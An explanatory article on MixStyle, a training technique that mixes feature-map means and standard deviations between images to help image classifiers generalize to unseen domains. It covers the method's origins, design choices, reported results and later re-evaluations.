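# MixStyle: mixing image styles inside a neural network for domain generalization

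## How does MixStyle create new styles during training?

MixStyle is a technique for training image-recognition networks to cope with kinds of images absent from their training data. During training, it gives the network's internal representation of one image some of the colour, contrast and texture of another, while the correct answer for the first image stays the same. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The same four authors extended it in *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), which the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published in 2023.

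MixStyle addresses the problem that a network that recognizes dogs in photographs may fail on sketches of dogs. This can happen because ordinary training assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the training images. The network can learn any regularity that separates the classes in training, including one that disappears when the look of the images changes. Researchers long suspected that convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, fail mainly because they rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that such networks rely mostly on local shape. Models for medical images relied on colour, and models for remote sensing relied more on texture.

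A domain is a source or kind of data with its own look, such as photographs, sketches or the images from one camera. Domain generalization means training a model on one or more source domains so that it works on a target domain absent from the training data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Domain Generalization*, distinguish this task from domain adaptation, where the model may also train on target images.

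Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built PACS, a standard benchmark for domain generalization, in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. It holds 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) and four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. In a leave-one-domain-out test, researchers train on three domains, measure accuracy on the fourth, and repeat until each domain has been the target. When sketch is the target, the network trains on 6,062 photos, paintings and cartoons and is tested on 3,929 sketches, according to the counts in *Fuse and Attend* (2022). Li and colleagues found that accuracy on a PACS domain dropped by 20.2% on average when a network was trained on the other three domains instead of that one.

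MixStyle works on feature maps. Each filter in a layer produces one map, also called a channel, which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image. The mean and standard deviation of each map, taken over all positions, are the image's feature statistics. They measure how much of a pattern the image contains and how much the response varies, but not where the pattern is.

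### The origin in style transfer

The link between these statistics and style comes from work on redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. Leon Gatys and colleagues showed that a network trained for classification already separates texture from structure. Statistics from its shallower layers, averaged over positions, capture the painting's texture, while features from its deeper layers, with positions kept, capture the photograph's structure. Their procedure adjusted the output image step by step until it matched both, which took minutes per image.

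Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, were trying to get the same quality from a network that produces the picture in a single pass. They noticed that the result should not depend on the contrast of the original photograph, and so they had the network remove it. Instance normalization shifts and rescales every feature map of every image separately:

$$\mathrm{IN}(f) = \gamma \, \frac{f - \mu(f)}{\sigma(f)} + \beta$$

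Here $f$ is a feature map, $\mu(f)$ and $\sigma(f)$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers the network learns for each channel. The older batch normalization uses the same formula but computes the mean and standard deviation over a whole batch of images, so it preserves differences between individual images.

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, doubted that contrast was the whole explanation. They equalized the contrast of all training images beforehand, and instance normalization kept its advantage over batch normalization. When they instead converted all training images to one common style beforehand, most of the advantage went away. Normalizing the statistics, they concluded, removes style in general. It was then a short step to put a different style in. Adaptive instance normalization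 (AdaIN) drops the learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and uses the statistics of a second image $f'$ in their place:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(f, f') = \sigma(f') \, \frac{f - \mu(f)}{\sigma(f)} + \mu(f')$$

Huang and Belongie explain this with the example of a channel that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average in that channel. AdaIN gives the photograph's feature map the same high average without changing its spatial layout. A second network, the decoder, then turns the altered features back into a picture. Huang and Belongie could also apply a style partially by interpolating between the original and restyled features.

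None of this involved recognizing objects, so to apply it to recognition, Zhou and colleagues had to show that the domains of a recognition benchmark differ in the same statistics. They used a ResNet-18, a common image network with four successive residual blocks, res1 to res4. They computed the means and standard deviations of the res1 output for images from all four PACS domains, then plotted them with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while keeping near neighbours close. The images formed separate clusters by domain, with smaller groupings inside them. Plots for each block showed that the statistics clustered by domain in res1 to res3 and by class in res4. This is good evidence that the early statistics carry information about the domain, but only a training experiment can settle whether they also carry information about the class.

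### The algorithm

MixStyle sits between two blocks of the network and acts on a batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step (64 images in the PACS experiments). It first gives every image a partner in one of two ways. In random mixing, it shuffles the batch and pairs each image with whichever one lands in its place. With three equally represented source domains, about a third of these pairs share a domain. In cross-domain mixing, half of the batch comes from one source domain and half from another, and each image exchanges statistics with a partner from the other half. Random mixing is more practical because it doesn't require knowing which domain each image belongs to.

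It then computes the feature statistics of each image. For channel $c$ of a map with height $H$ and width $W$:

$$\mu(f)_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} f_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma(f)_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\bigl(f_{c,h,w} - \mu(f)_c\bigr)^2}$$

Next it draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each image, from the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$ with $\alpha = 0.1$. One value of $\lambda$ serves all channels of the image, and it sets the share of the image's own statistics in the mixture:

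$$\gamma_{mix} = \lambda\,\sigma(f) + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(f'), \qquad \beta_{mix} = \lambda\,\mu(f) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(f')$$

Last, it normalizes the image's own features and rescales them with the mixed statistics:

$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(f, f') = \gamma_{mix}\,\frac{f - \mu(f)}{\sigma(f)} + \beta_{mix}$$

The result goes on to the next block, and the network learns to predict the label of the original image. The partner image contributes only two numbers per channel. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula is exactly AdaIN. In general, the formula expands to $\lambda f + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(f, f')$, which is Huang and Belongie's partial style transfer with a random strength. Unlike that method, MixStyle works inside the classifier during training and has no decoder, so it never produces a restyled image.

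Suppose a channel has four positions, where the image's features are (1, 3, 1, 3), with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the partner's are (10, 2, 2, 10), with mean 6 and standard deviation 4. Normalizing the image's features gives (−1, 1, −1, 1). With $\lambda = 0.9$, the mixed mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 and the mixed standard deviation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so the output is (1.1, 3.7, 1.1, 3.7). With $\lambda = 0$, the output is (2, 10, 2, 10), the same as AdaIN's. Both outputs keep the image's low-high-low-high pattern rather than the partner's high-low-low-high one, and only the mean and standard deviation change. MixStyle can therefore imitate a change of colour, lighting or texture, but it helps little with rotation or a new viewpoint, where Zhou and colleagues expect it to be less effective.

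MixStyle usually blends two styles only slightly. It draws the mixing weight from $\mathrm{Beta}(0.1, 0.1)$, and about 81% of draws lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Most draws therefore leave an image's style nearly unchanged or nearly replace it with its partner's, and fewer than one in five produces a style well between the two.

MixStyle is also active in only half of the forward passes, so the network still trains on unaltered features, the kind it will process in use. The authors' code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces under *mixstyle-release*, makes this random choice separately at each insertion point, so with MixStyle after three blocks, one batch in eight is not altered at all. At any single insertion point, about 70% of images mostly keep their own style (the inactive half plus those with a mixing weight near 1), about 20% get a style close to another image's, and about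 10% get a blend.

MixStyle is off at test time because its purpose is to vary the training data. The finished network therefore takes no more computation to run than one trained without it.

Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which are calculated by tracing the error back through the network's computations. MixStyle blocks gradients at $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so training treats these statistics as constants. Zhou and colleagues explain that training could otherwise erase the augmentation. This might happen if the earlier layers learned to give all images the same statistics, because mixing them would then change nothing.

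### Which parts of the design matter

The choice with the largest effect is where in the network to put MixStyle. Zhou and colleagues compared placements using a ResNet-18 on PACS and a ResNet-50 on person re-identification, in which a network searches a collection for pictures of the same person from other cameras. They trained the ResNet-50 on one re-identification dataset and tested it on another. They scored re-identification by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the search ranks the right pictures first.

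| MixStyle after | PACS accuracy (%) | Re-identification mAP |
|---|---|---|
| no block | 79.5 | 19.3 |
| res1 | 80.1 | 22.6 |
| res1 and res2 | 81.6 | **23.8** |
| res1, res2 and res3 | **82.8** | 22.0 |
| res2 and res3 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| res1 and res4 | 76.3 | 11.1 |
| all four blocks | 75.6 | 10.2 |

Applying MixStyle to several early blocks works better than applying it to one, and the best combination depends on the task. Including the last block, res4, makes results much worse on both tasks. Compared with using res1 alone, using res1 and res4 lowers PACS accuracy from 80.1 to 76.3 and halves mAP.

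This happens because a ResNet averages each of res4's maps over all positions and passes only these means to the layer that predicts the class. The means therefore encode the class, as the t-SNE plots also indicated. MixStyle normalizes each map to mean zero, then scales and shifts it, so its mean becomes $\beta_{mix}$. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the prediction layer receives the partner's means almost unchanged, together with the original image's label. Given the distribution of $\lambda$ and that MixStyle is active half the time, this happens to about one training example in five. If the image shows a horse and the partner a guitar, the network is learning to classify a guitar as a horse. The mismatch is more frequent in re-identification, because each person is a separate class and two random images rarely show the same person. This probably explains the steeper fall there.

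The table is of limited help in choosing layers for a new task, because repeating the comparison requires labelled images from the target domain, which aren't available in domain generalization. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear which layers are right for a new task. In the notes with the code on Ecosyste.ms, they suggest res1 and res2 for anyone who wants one setting for every task. On PACS, that choice gains 2.1 points, compared with 3.3 for the best placement.

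The other design choices matter much less. Mixing the statistics of two images reached 82.8±0.4 on PACS, against 82.1±0.5 for replacing one image's statistics with the other's, as AdaIN does. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of styles that interpolation produces. The margin is small partly because, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is close enough to 0 in a large share of cases that mixing amounts to replacement. Their test of $\alpha$ also fits poorly with the interpolation explanation. A larger $\alpha$ makes intermediate values of $\lambda$ more common (at 0.4, only about 48% of draws lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1), yet accuracy fell from 82.8 to 81.7 as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.4, then levelled off. If blended styles were the main source of the benefit, one would expect accuracy to rise. A plausible alternative is that mixing does better because it leaves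 more images close to their own style, which happens when $\lambda$ is near 1 but never under replacement. In re-identification and in a video-game task, varying $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3 made little difference.

When MixStyle is applied at several blocks, each image can keep one partner throughout or get a new one at every block. New partners gave 82.8±0.4 and fixed ones 82.4±0.5, a gap well within the spread of the results. The authors think the extra noise from new partners probably acts as a mild regularizer, discouraging the network from memorizing its training images.

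Requiring the partner image to come from another domain also makes little difference. Cross-domain mixing scored 83.7 on PACS, against 82.8 for random mixing. Random mixing scored higher, 65.5 to 64.8, on Office-Home, a benchmark of about 15,500 pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes and four domains. Zhou and colleagues infer that each domain contains sub-domains, so even two images from the same domain can produce a new style. The smaller groupings inside each cluster of the t-SNE plot are consistent with this. The comparison tests the inference only indirectly, because with three equally represented source domains, about two thirds of random pairs cross domains anyway, and those pairs alone could account for most of the gain from random mixing.

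## How much did it help in the authors' own experiments?

On PACS, MixStyle raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy by 3.3 points with random mixing and by 4.2 with cross-domain mixing. Zhou and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on the source domains. They averaged the results of five runs with different random seeds.

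They ran the same leave-one-domain-out test on Office-Home and on Digits-DG, which combines four collections of digit images: MNIST (handwritten digits), MNIST-M (the same digits on coloured backgrounds), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and SYN (computer-generated digits). The averages hide large differences between target domains:

| Dataset | Target domain | Ordinary training (%) | MixStyle, random mixing (%) | Change |
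|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art painting | 77.0 | 82.3 | +5.3 |
| | cartoon | 75.9 | 79.0 | +3.1 |
| | photo | 96.0 | 96.3 | +0.3 |
| | sketch | 69.2 | 73.8 | +4.6 |
| Office-Home | art | 58.9 | 58.7 | −0.2 |
| | clipart | 49.4 | 53.4 | +4.0 |
| | product | 74.3 | 74.2 | −0.1 |
| | real-world | 76.2 | 75.9 | −0.3 |
| Digits-DG | MNIST | 95.8 | 96.5 | +0.7 |
| | MNIST-M | 58.8 | 63.5 | +4.7 |
| | SVHN | 61.7 | 64.7 | +3.0 |
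| | SYN | 78.6 | 81.2 | +2.6 |

On PACS, nearly all of the gain came from art, cartoon and sketch. Photo had little room to improve, probably because the network had already learned from ImageNet's photographs. Cross-domain mixing did even better on art (84.1) and sketch (75.9), but not on cartoon or photo.

Zhou and colleagues also tested on PACS whether mixing styles within a domain helps. They filled each batch with images from a single domain, so MixStyle could only mix styles within that domain. Accuracy reached 80.4%, 0.9 points above ordinary training, compared with a gain of 4.2 points when every pair crossed domains. Mixing within a domain therefore seems to help a little, but most of the benefit comes from mixing across domains. The 0.9-point gain is hard to interpret, though, because the ordinary training used mixed-domain batches, and switching to single-domain batches changes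 the training in other ways too.

On Office-Home, average accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 65.5%, and the whole gain came from clipart. Accuracy on the other three domains fell slightly, by amounts close to the spread between runs. It fell further on those three with cross-domain mixing (to 57.3% on art, for example), which cancelled almost all of clipart's gain.

In their extended paper, the authors explain the Office-Home results by arguing that its domains differ more in viewpoint than in style, and MixStyle cannot imitate changes in viewpoint. Their sample pictures of beds from the art, product and real-world domains look alike except for the angle. The explanation fits the result for clipart, whose drawings look least like photographs, but it remains a conjecture because none of their experiments changed the viewpoint while holding the style fixed.

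### Comparison with other training methods

Zhou and colleagues also tested five general-purpose methods that alter training data to stop a network from memorizing it. Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion. Manifold Mixup does this to features inside the network, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, and DropBlock blanks out patches of the feature maps.

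The most demanding comparison was with L2A-OT, an earlier method by three of the four MixStyle authors. L2A-OT trains a second network to generate images that differ as much as possible from the source domains, then adds those images to the training data. It needs much more memory and training time than MixStyle.

| Method | PACS (%) | Office-Home (%) | Digits-DG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5 | 64.7 | 73.7 |
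| Manifold Mixup | 76.2 | 62.8 | 71.7 |
| CutMix | 76.8 | 64.1 | 71.8 |
| Cutout | 78.3 | 63.9 | 74.1 |
| Mixup | 78.5 | 64.6 | 72.7 |
| DropBlock | 79.2 | 64.1 | 75.3 |
| L2A-OT | 82.8 | 65.6 | **78.1** |
| MixStyle, random mixing | 82.8 | 65.5 | 76.5 |
| MixStyle, cross-domain mixing | **83.7** | 64.8 | – |

None of the five general-purpose methods beat ordinary training on PACS or Office-Home. Zhou and colleagues argue that DropBlock, for example, pushes a network to find more patterns that distinguish the classes but doesn't prepare it for unfamiliar styles.

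The comparison somewhat favours MixStyle. The general-purpose methods used the settings from their original papers, which addressed ordinary image classification, while MixStyle used the placement that scored highest on the PACS test domains. But its advantage doesn't depend on that placement. With MixStyle after res1 and res2 only, accuracy on PACS was still 2.4 points higher than with DropBlock.

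Zhou and colleagues tested a variant of Mixup to show that mixing styles inside the network works better than mixing pixels. Like MixStyle, the variant kept the first image's label instead of blending the two labels, and it scored 77.3% on PACS. But by their description, it also drew the mixing weight uniformly between 0 and 1, so the second image would dominate about half of the blends, which would still have the first image's label. This mislabelling could by itself explain a low score, so the result is weak evidence about whether mixing pixels or features works better.

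MixStyle with random mixing matched L2A-OT on PACS and came within 0.1 points of it on Office-Home, but fell 1.6 points short on Digits-DG. Most of that shortfall comes from the photographed house numbers, where L2A-OT reached 68.6% and MixStyle 64.7%. MixStyle's main advantage over L2A-OT is therefore that it is simpler and needs less computation.

### Recognizing people on unfamiliar cameras

In person re-identification, the network learns to classify the people in its training set. At test time, its last layer is removed and pictures are compared using the features from the layer before it, so the network can match pictures of people who were not in the training set.

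Researchers usually train and test on the same cameras, but the two datasets in this experiment come from different ones. Market1501 has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras, and Duke has 36,411 images of 1,812 people from eight. The datasets differ in background, lighting, resolution and viewpoint. The tests used a ResNet-50 and OSNet, a network designed for re-identification, both with MixStyle after the first two blocks. The scores are mAP:

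| Network and training | Market1501 to Duke | Duke to Market1501 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| with random erasing | 14.3 | 16.1 |
| with DropBlock | 18.2 | 19.7 |
| with MixStyle, random mixing | **23.8** | 24.1 |
| with MixStyle, cross-domain mixing | 23.4 | **24.7** |
| OSNet | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| with random erasing | 20.5 | 22.4 |
| with DropBlock | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| with MixStyle, random mixing | 27.2 | 27.8 |
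| with MixStyle, cross-domain mixing | **27.3** | **29.0** |

MixStyle improved both networks in both directions. ResNet-50 gained over 4 points each way, but OSNet gained only 1.4 points when trained on Market1501 and tested on Duke. These scores have no measure of spread, so that smaller gain is less certain.

Random erasing lowered every score when the cameras changed between training and testing, even though it was a default step in training re-identification networks. It covers a random rectangle of each training picture with random values to imitate an object blocking the view.

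On Duke, ResNet-50 ranked a correct picture first in 35.4% of searches without MixStyle and at most 43.3% with it, so the top result was still the wrong person in more than half of searches.

### Playing unseen levels of a video game

Zhou and colleagues also tried MixStyle in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character collects gold coins while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. The program trained on 500 levels and then played new levels, all at the highest difficulty. They applied MixStyle after the first two groups of layers in the convolutional network that chose the program's moves. They could use only random mixing, because game levels have no obvious division into domains.

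They added MixStyle to two existing training methods. One combined data augmentation with weight decay, which discourages large network weights. The other was IBAC-SNI, which Maximilian Igl and colleagues developed for this problem in 2019. Igl's group had found that common forms of random noise, such as dropout, can hurt reinforcement learning because the program's own moves generate its training data, so noise that makes it play worse also makes that data worse. IBAC-SNI limits this effect by combining a noisy version of the network with a noise-free one.

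The paper plots performance over training. With MixStyle, the simpler method scored clearly higher on unseen levels, about as high as IBAC-SNI alone, and its results varied less. Adding MixStyle to IBAC-SNI raised scores further. The gap between training and test performance also narrowed for both methods. MixStyle is itself a form of random noise, so it was not obvious that it would help here. The curves can't separate the effect of a new look from that of a new layout, because unseen levels may differ in both and were also harder on average.

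### Learning from images without labels

The 2021 version of the extended paper also tests MixStyle when only a few source images have labels. With 10 labelled images per class from each of three source domains, PACS provides 210 labels instead of several thousand. Zhou and colleagues first trained on the labelled images alone, and MixStyle raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 69.7%, a gain nearly twice as large as with full labels. With five labels per class, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 61.1%.

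To use the remaining images, they combined MixStyle with FixMatch, which trains a network on its own confident predictions. The network first classifies a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, such as a flipped or cropped one. If it assigns a class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the image's label, and the network is trained to predict it from a heavily altered copy. MixStyle mixes feature statistics between the labelled images and those with predicted labels, so the labelled images also take on styles from the much larger unlabelled set.

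Training uses two losses, which measure the network's errors on the two kinds of image:

$$\ell_{s} = \sum_i \mathcal{H}\bigl(q_i,\, p(y \mid a(x_i))\bigr), \qquad \ell_{u} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\bigl(\max(p'_i) \ge 0.95\bigr)\, \mathcal{H}\bigl(q'_i,\, p(y \mid A(x'_i))\bigr)$$

In the first formula, $x_i$ is a labelled image, $q_i$ is its true label and $a$ is a slight alteration. $\mathcal{H}$ is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the label a high probability. In the second formula, $x'_i$ is an unlabelled image, $p'_i$ contains the network's predicted probabilities for a slightly altered copy of it, $q'_i$ is the guessed label and $A$ is a heavy alteration. $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the guessed label's probability is high enough and 0 otherwise, so uncertain guesses contribute nothing.

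The main competitor was StyleMatch, another method by Kaiyang Zhou, with different co-authors. It also builds on FixMatch, but it redraws whole images in other styles. The table gives average accuracy over five random choices of labelled images:

| Training | PACS, 10 labels (%) | PACS, 5 labels (%) | Office-Home, 10 labels (%) | Office-Home, 5 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, labelled images only | 63.4 | 54.8 | 57.1 | 52.4 |
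| MixStyle, labelled images only | 69.7 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| FixMatch | 77.1 | 74.9 | 57.9 | 55.4 |
| StyleMatch | 80.4 | **80.3** | **59.6** | **56.7** |
| MixStyle with unlabelled images | **81.2** | 78.8 | 59.2 | 55.7 |

On PACS, MixStyle trained with 10 labels per class plus unlabelled images did better than ordinary training on all the labels, which reached 79.5%. Much of that accuracy comes from FixMatch, which reached 77.1% without any style mixing. MixStyle's 0.8-point lead over StyleMatch is weak evidence of an improvement, because Galappaththige (2024) reported a spread of 1.2 points between runs of FixMatch on PACS with 10 labels per class. MixStyle's 4.1-point lead over FixMatch is more convincing.

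StyleMatch leads in the other three columns. With five labels on PACS, its advantage comes from sketches, where it reached 79.1% and MixStyle 70.7%. MixStyle was ahead on art and photo. However, StyleMatch took 96 seconds per pass through the training data in Galappaththige's measurements, while FixMatch took 44. MixStyle adds only simple arithmetic on feature maps, so its training time should be much closer to FixMatch's.

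When the network trained on Office-Home with 10 labelled images per class and no unlabelled ones, MixStyle again raised accuracy on clipart, from 43.5% to 47.1%, and lowered it on the other three domains. Seeing the same pattern with far fewer labels makes it less likely that the clipart gain was an accident of one training setup.

### Adapting to a known target

The same procedure works for domain adaptation, where unlabelled images from the target domain are available during training. Zhou and colleagues mixed the statistics of labelled source images with those of target images that had confident guessed labels. They first tested this on VisDA-17, which has 152,397 labelled pictures rendered from 3D models and 55,388 unlabelled real photographs, in 12 classes. A ResNet-101 trained only on the rendered pictures classified 52.4% of the photographs correctly, averaged over classes. FixMatch,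 which uses guessed labels without mixing styles, raised this to 77.1%, and MixStyle raised it to 80.0%, so most of the improvement came from the guessed labels and 2.9 points came from style mixing. STAR, a method designed for adaptation, scored 82.7%. Zhou and colleagues aimed to show that such a simple change could help, not to beat the best adaptation methods.

They suggest that MixStyle works here because it also helps on domains the network has trained on, which now include the target. They offer little evidence for this. On held-out images from the PACS source domains, MixStyle raised average accuracy from 99.50% to 99.56%. This shows that MixStyle doesn't hurt accuracy on familiar domains, but the baseline was already too high for the test to show much benefit.

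The second test used PACS, with three labelled source domains and the fourth as the unlabelled target. MixStyle averaged 92.6%, compared with 90.3% for FixMatch. Almost all of the difference came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 80.2% to 88.9%, while art and cartoon changed by about half a point or less. When training had included no sketches and only 10 labels per class, adding MixStyle to FixMatch had slightly lowered accuracy on sketches, from 73.8% to 73.1%. The results probably differ because a mixture always lies between the two styles being mixed. Mixing photos, paintings and cartoons may never produce anything close to a line drawing, whereas a single real sketch in the batch supplies that style directly.

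## Do the gains hold in later tests?

The most damaging result for MixStyle came within a year of its publication. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) tested it on five datasets and found that it lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points compared with ordinary training. They were comparing existing methods with their own, SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps.

### The re-run on five datasets

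Cha and colleagues followed DomainBed, a protocol that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published in 2020. Earlier researchers had tuned and tested their methods in different ways, so a higher score could come from better tuning instead of a better method. Under DomainBed, researchers use the same network, data splits and tuning procedure for every method. They hold out some of the source images and keep the model that classifies those best.

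Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training on the pooled source data, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), did about as well as the specialized methods or better. Cha and colleagues list the DomainBed scores of 13 such methods. Only four averaged higher than ordinary training, by at most 1.2 points.

The full DomainBed search takes about 4,142 training runs per method, which Cha and colleagues cut to 396 by trying fewer settings. Their baseline didn't suffer: ordinary training averaged 64.2%, compared with 63.3% in DomainBed's own runs, partly because they trained three times as long on the largest dataset. The table orders the datasets by number of classes:

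| Dataset | Classes | Domains | Ordinary training (%) | MixStyle (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 5 | four photo collections | 77.3 | 77.9 | +0.6 |
| PACS | 7 | photo, art, cartoon, sketch | 84.2 | 85.2 | +1.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | wildlife cameras at four locations | 47.8 | 44.0 | −3.8 |
| Office-Home | 65 | art, clipart, product, real-world | 67.6 | 60.4 | −7.2 |
| DomainNet | 345 | six, from photos to quick drawings | 44.0 | 34.0 | −10.0 |
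| Average | | | 64.2 | 60.3 | −3.9 |

The two gains are small and the three losses are large. The gain on PACS also depends on which baseline is used, because DomainBed's own run of ordinary training reached 85.5%, slightly above MixStyle. PACS scores vary a good deal between runs as well. With sketch as the target, MixStyle's standard error over three runs was 2.3 points.

Zhou and colleagues had used a ResNet-18 for PACS, but in the re-run Cha and colleagues used a ResNet-50. They trained it with the Adam optimizer at low learning rates, on batches with 32 images from each source domain instead of 64 images in total. They selected models on held-out source images, whereas the original experiments used the MixStyle placement with the highest accuracy on the PACS target domains.

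The original experiments and the re-run used the same MixStyle settings. Both applied it after res1, res2 and res3, with $\alpha = 0.1$, and had it active half of the time. So the losses don't come from putting it after res4, which is known to ruin its performance. But Cha and colleagues tuned these settings on PACS alone and reused them on the other four datasets. They also used cross-domain mixing, which had done slightly worse than random mixing on Office-Home in the original experiments. That choice might explain a small loss, but hardly seven points. Since all these things changed together, we can't tell from the re-run which of them mattered.

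The Office-Home score still looks odd. With cross-domain mixing, the larger ResNet-50 reached only 60.4%, while the original ResNet-18 had reached 64.8%. Ordinary training did better on the larger network (67.6% against 64.7%), so if MixStyle simply had no effect on Office-Home, the ResNet-50 should still have scored higher. MixStyle seems to have interacted badly with something in the new training setup.

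A style-based method can work under DomainBed's rules. SagNet, which Hyeonseob Nam and colleagues designed to make networks rely less on style, reached 68.1% on Office-Home in DomainBed's tests, 1.6 points above ordinary training. But on DomainNet it scored 0.6 points below ordinary training.

### Very small networks

*On-Device Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a later study led by Kaiyang Zhou, the first author of the MixStyle papers, also found modest gains. The study looked for ways to train networks small enough for phones and other low-power devices. Its main network, MobileNetV3-Small, has 1.5 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million in a ResNet-50.

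The researchers built new tests from seven existing image collections. A scene-recognition network sorted the images of each class into ten clusters by visual context. They trained on half of the clusters and tested on the other half, so the two sets could differ in background, viewpoint, contrast or style. Each dataset had 1,600 training images and another 400 from the same clusters for choosing the model.

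One study compared MixStyle with its later variant EFDMix and with knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a large one's output probabilities. The study's own method, OKD, also trains the small network to copy the large one's outputs on heavily distorted images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | MixStyle (%) | EFDMix (%) | Distillation (%) | OKD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
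| Aircraft | 21.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Cars | 18.2 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| Common objects | 78.6 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| Tools and equipment | 38.5 | 37.5 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 42.0 |
| Mammals | 34.4 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| Pets | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Human actions | 42.2 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 46.6 | 50.4 |
| Average | 42.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 50.5 |

MixStyle gained 1.2 points on average, and distillation gained 4.5. The comparison isn't quite even, because distillation needs a large network to copy, here a ResNet-50 that scored 60.2%. Distillation could also be compatible with methods like MixStyle, but Zhou, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether combining them would help. OKD makes its distorted images with Mixup and CutMix, which both lowered accuracy on PACS in the original MixStyle experiments. Mixup and CutMix may work better here because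 the large network supplies a target for each distorted image.

On PACS, MixStyle raised the small network's accuracy from 72.3% to 73.0%. On Office-Home, accuracy was 53.9% with or without it. In the seven-dataset test, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also tried two microcontroller networks half the size of MobileNetV3-Small, and MixStyle did worse than ordinary training on both. A plausible reason is that such a small network has too little capacity to learn the classes in many styles at once, but they didn't test this.

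In their Office-Home test, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues selected models on held-out source images, as the re-run in *SWAD* did, and accuracy didn't fall. The selection rule is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the seven-point loss in the re-run, though the two tests used very different networks, a MobileNet and a ResNet-50.

### Transformers and large pretrained models

Most tests of MixStyle use convolutional networks, but many newer vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how they relate. Nie and Yue (2026) tried MixStyle on one network of each kind in *Physical Knot Classification Beyond Accuracy*. They trained on 768 photographs of loosely tied knots and tested on 480 photographs of the same ten types of knot pulled tight.

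With MixStyle, a ResNet-50 improved from 93.96% to 95.63%, while a Swin transformer fell from 97.50% to 97.08%. On 480 test images, that is eight more correct answers for the ResNet and two fewer for the transformer. Nie and Yue consider differences below about two points to be within sampling uncertainty. In their main results, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 95.83% over three runs, so the gain may come more from a weak baseline run than from MixStyle. Tightening a knot also changes its shape, and MixStyle doesn't simulate changes in shape.

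Other ways of varying style can also help a transformer. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) tests StyleMixDG, which restyles whole training images, on segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a street scene. With training images from a video game, StyleMixDG raised a small transformer's score from 35.14 to 40.00, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. A method that mainly alters colour gave mixed results on the same transformer. The paper links this to earlier findings that transformers rely less on texture than convolutional networks do. If that is right, MixStyle may have less to correct in a transformer. StyleMixDG doesn't mix feature statistics as MixStyle does, so its success is not direct evidence that MixStyle would help.

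Pretraining has changed even more than architecture. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, many of them drawings, paintings and clip art. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ordinary training with features from such models averaged 95.0% to 98.6% on PACS for three sizes of CLIP, and 87.6% to 96.1% for three sizes of DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. MixStyle's best result with a ResNet-18 was 83.7%. With the largest CLIP model, a perfect method could add only 1.4 points, so PACS is now a weak test of whether style mixing is useful.

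Harder images remain a problem for domain generalization methods, even with large-scale pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, scored every test image in five datasets by how closely CLIP matched it to its class name before further training. They then trained CLIP with a range of domain generalization methods, though MixStyle was not in their main comparison. The best single method averaged 84.7% accuracy on well-matched images and 57.1% on poorly matched ones, compared with 71.1% and 47.0% for ordinary training.

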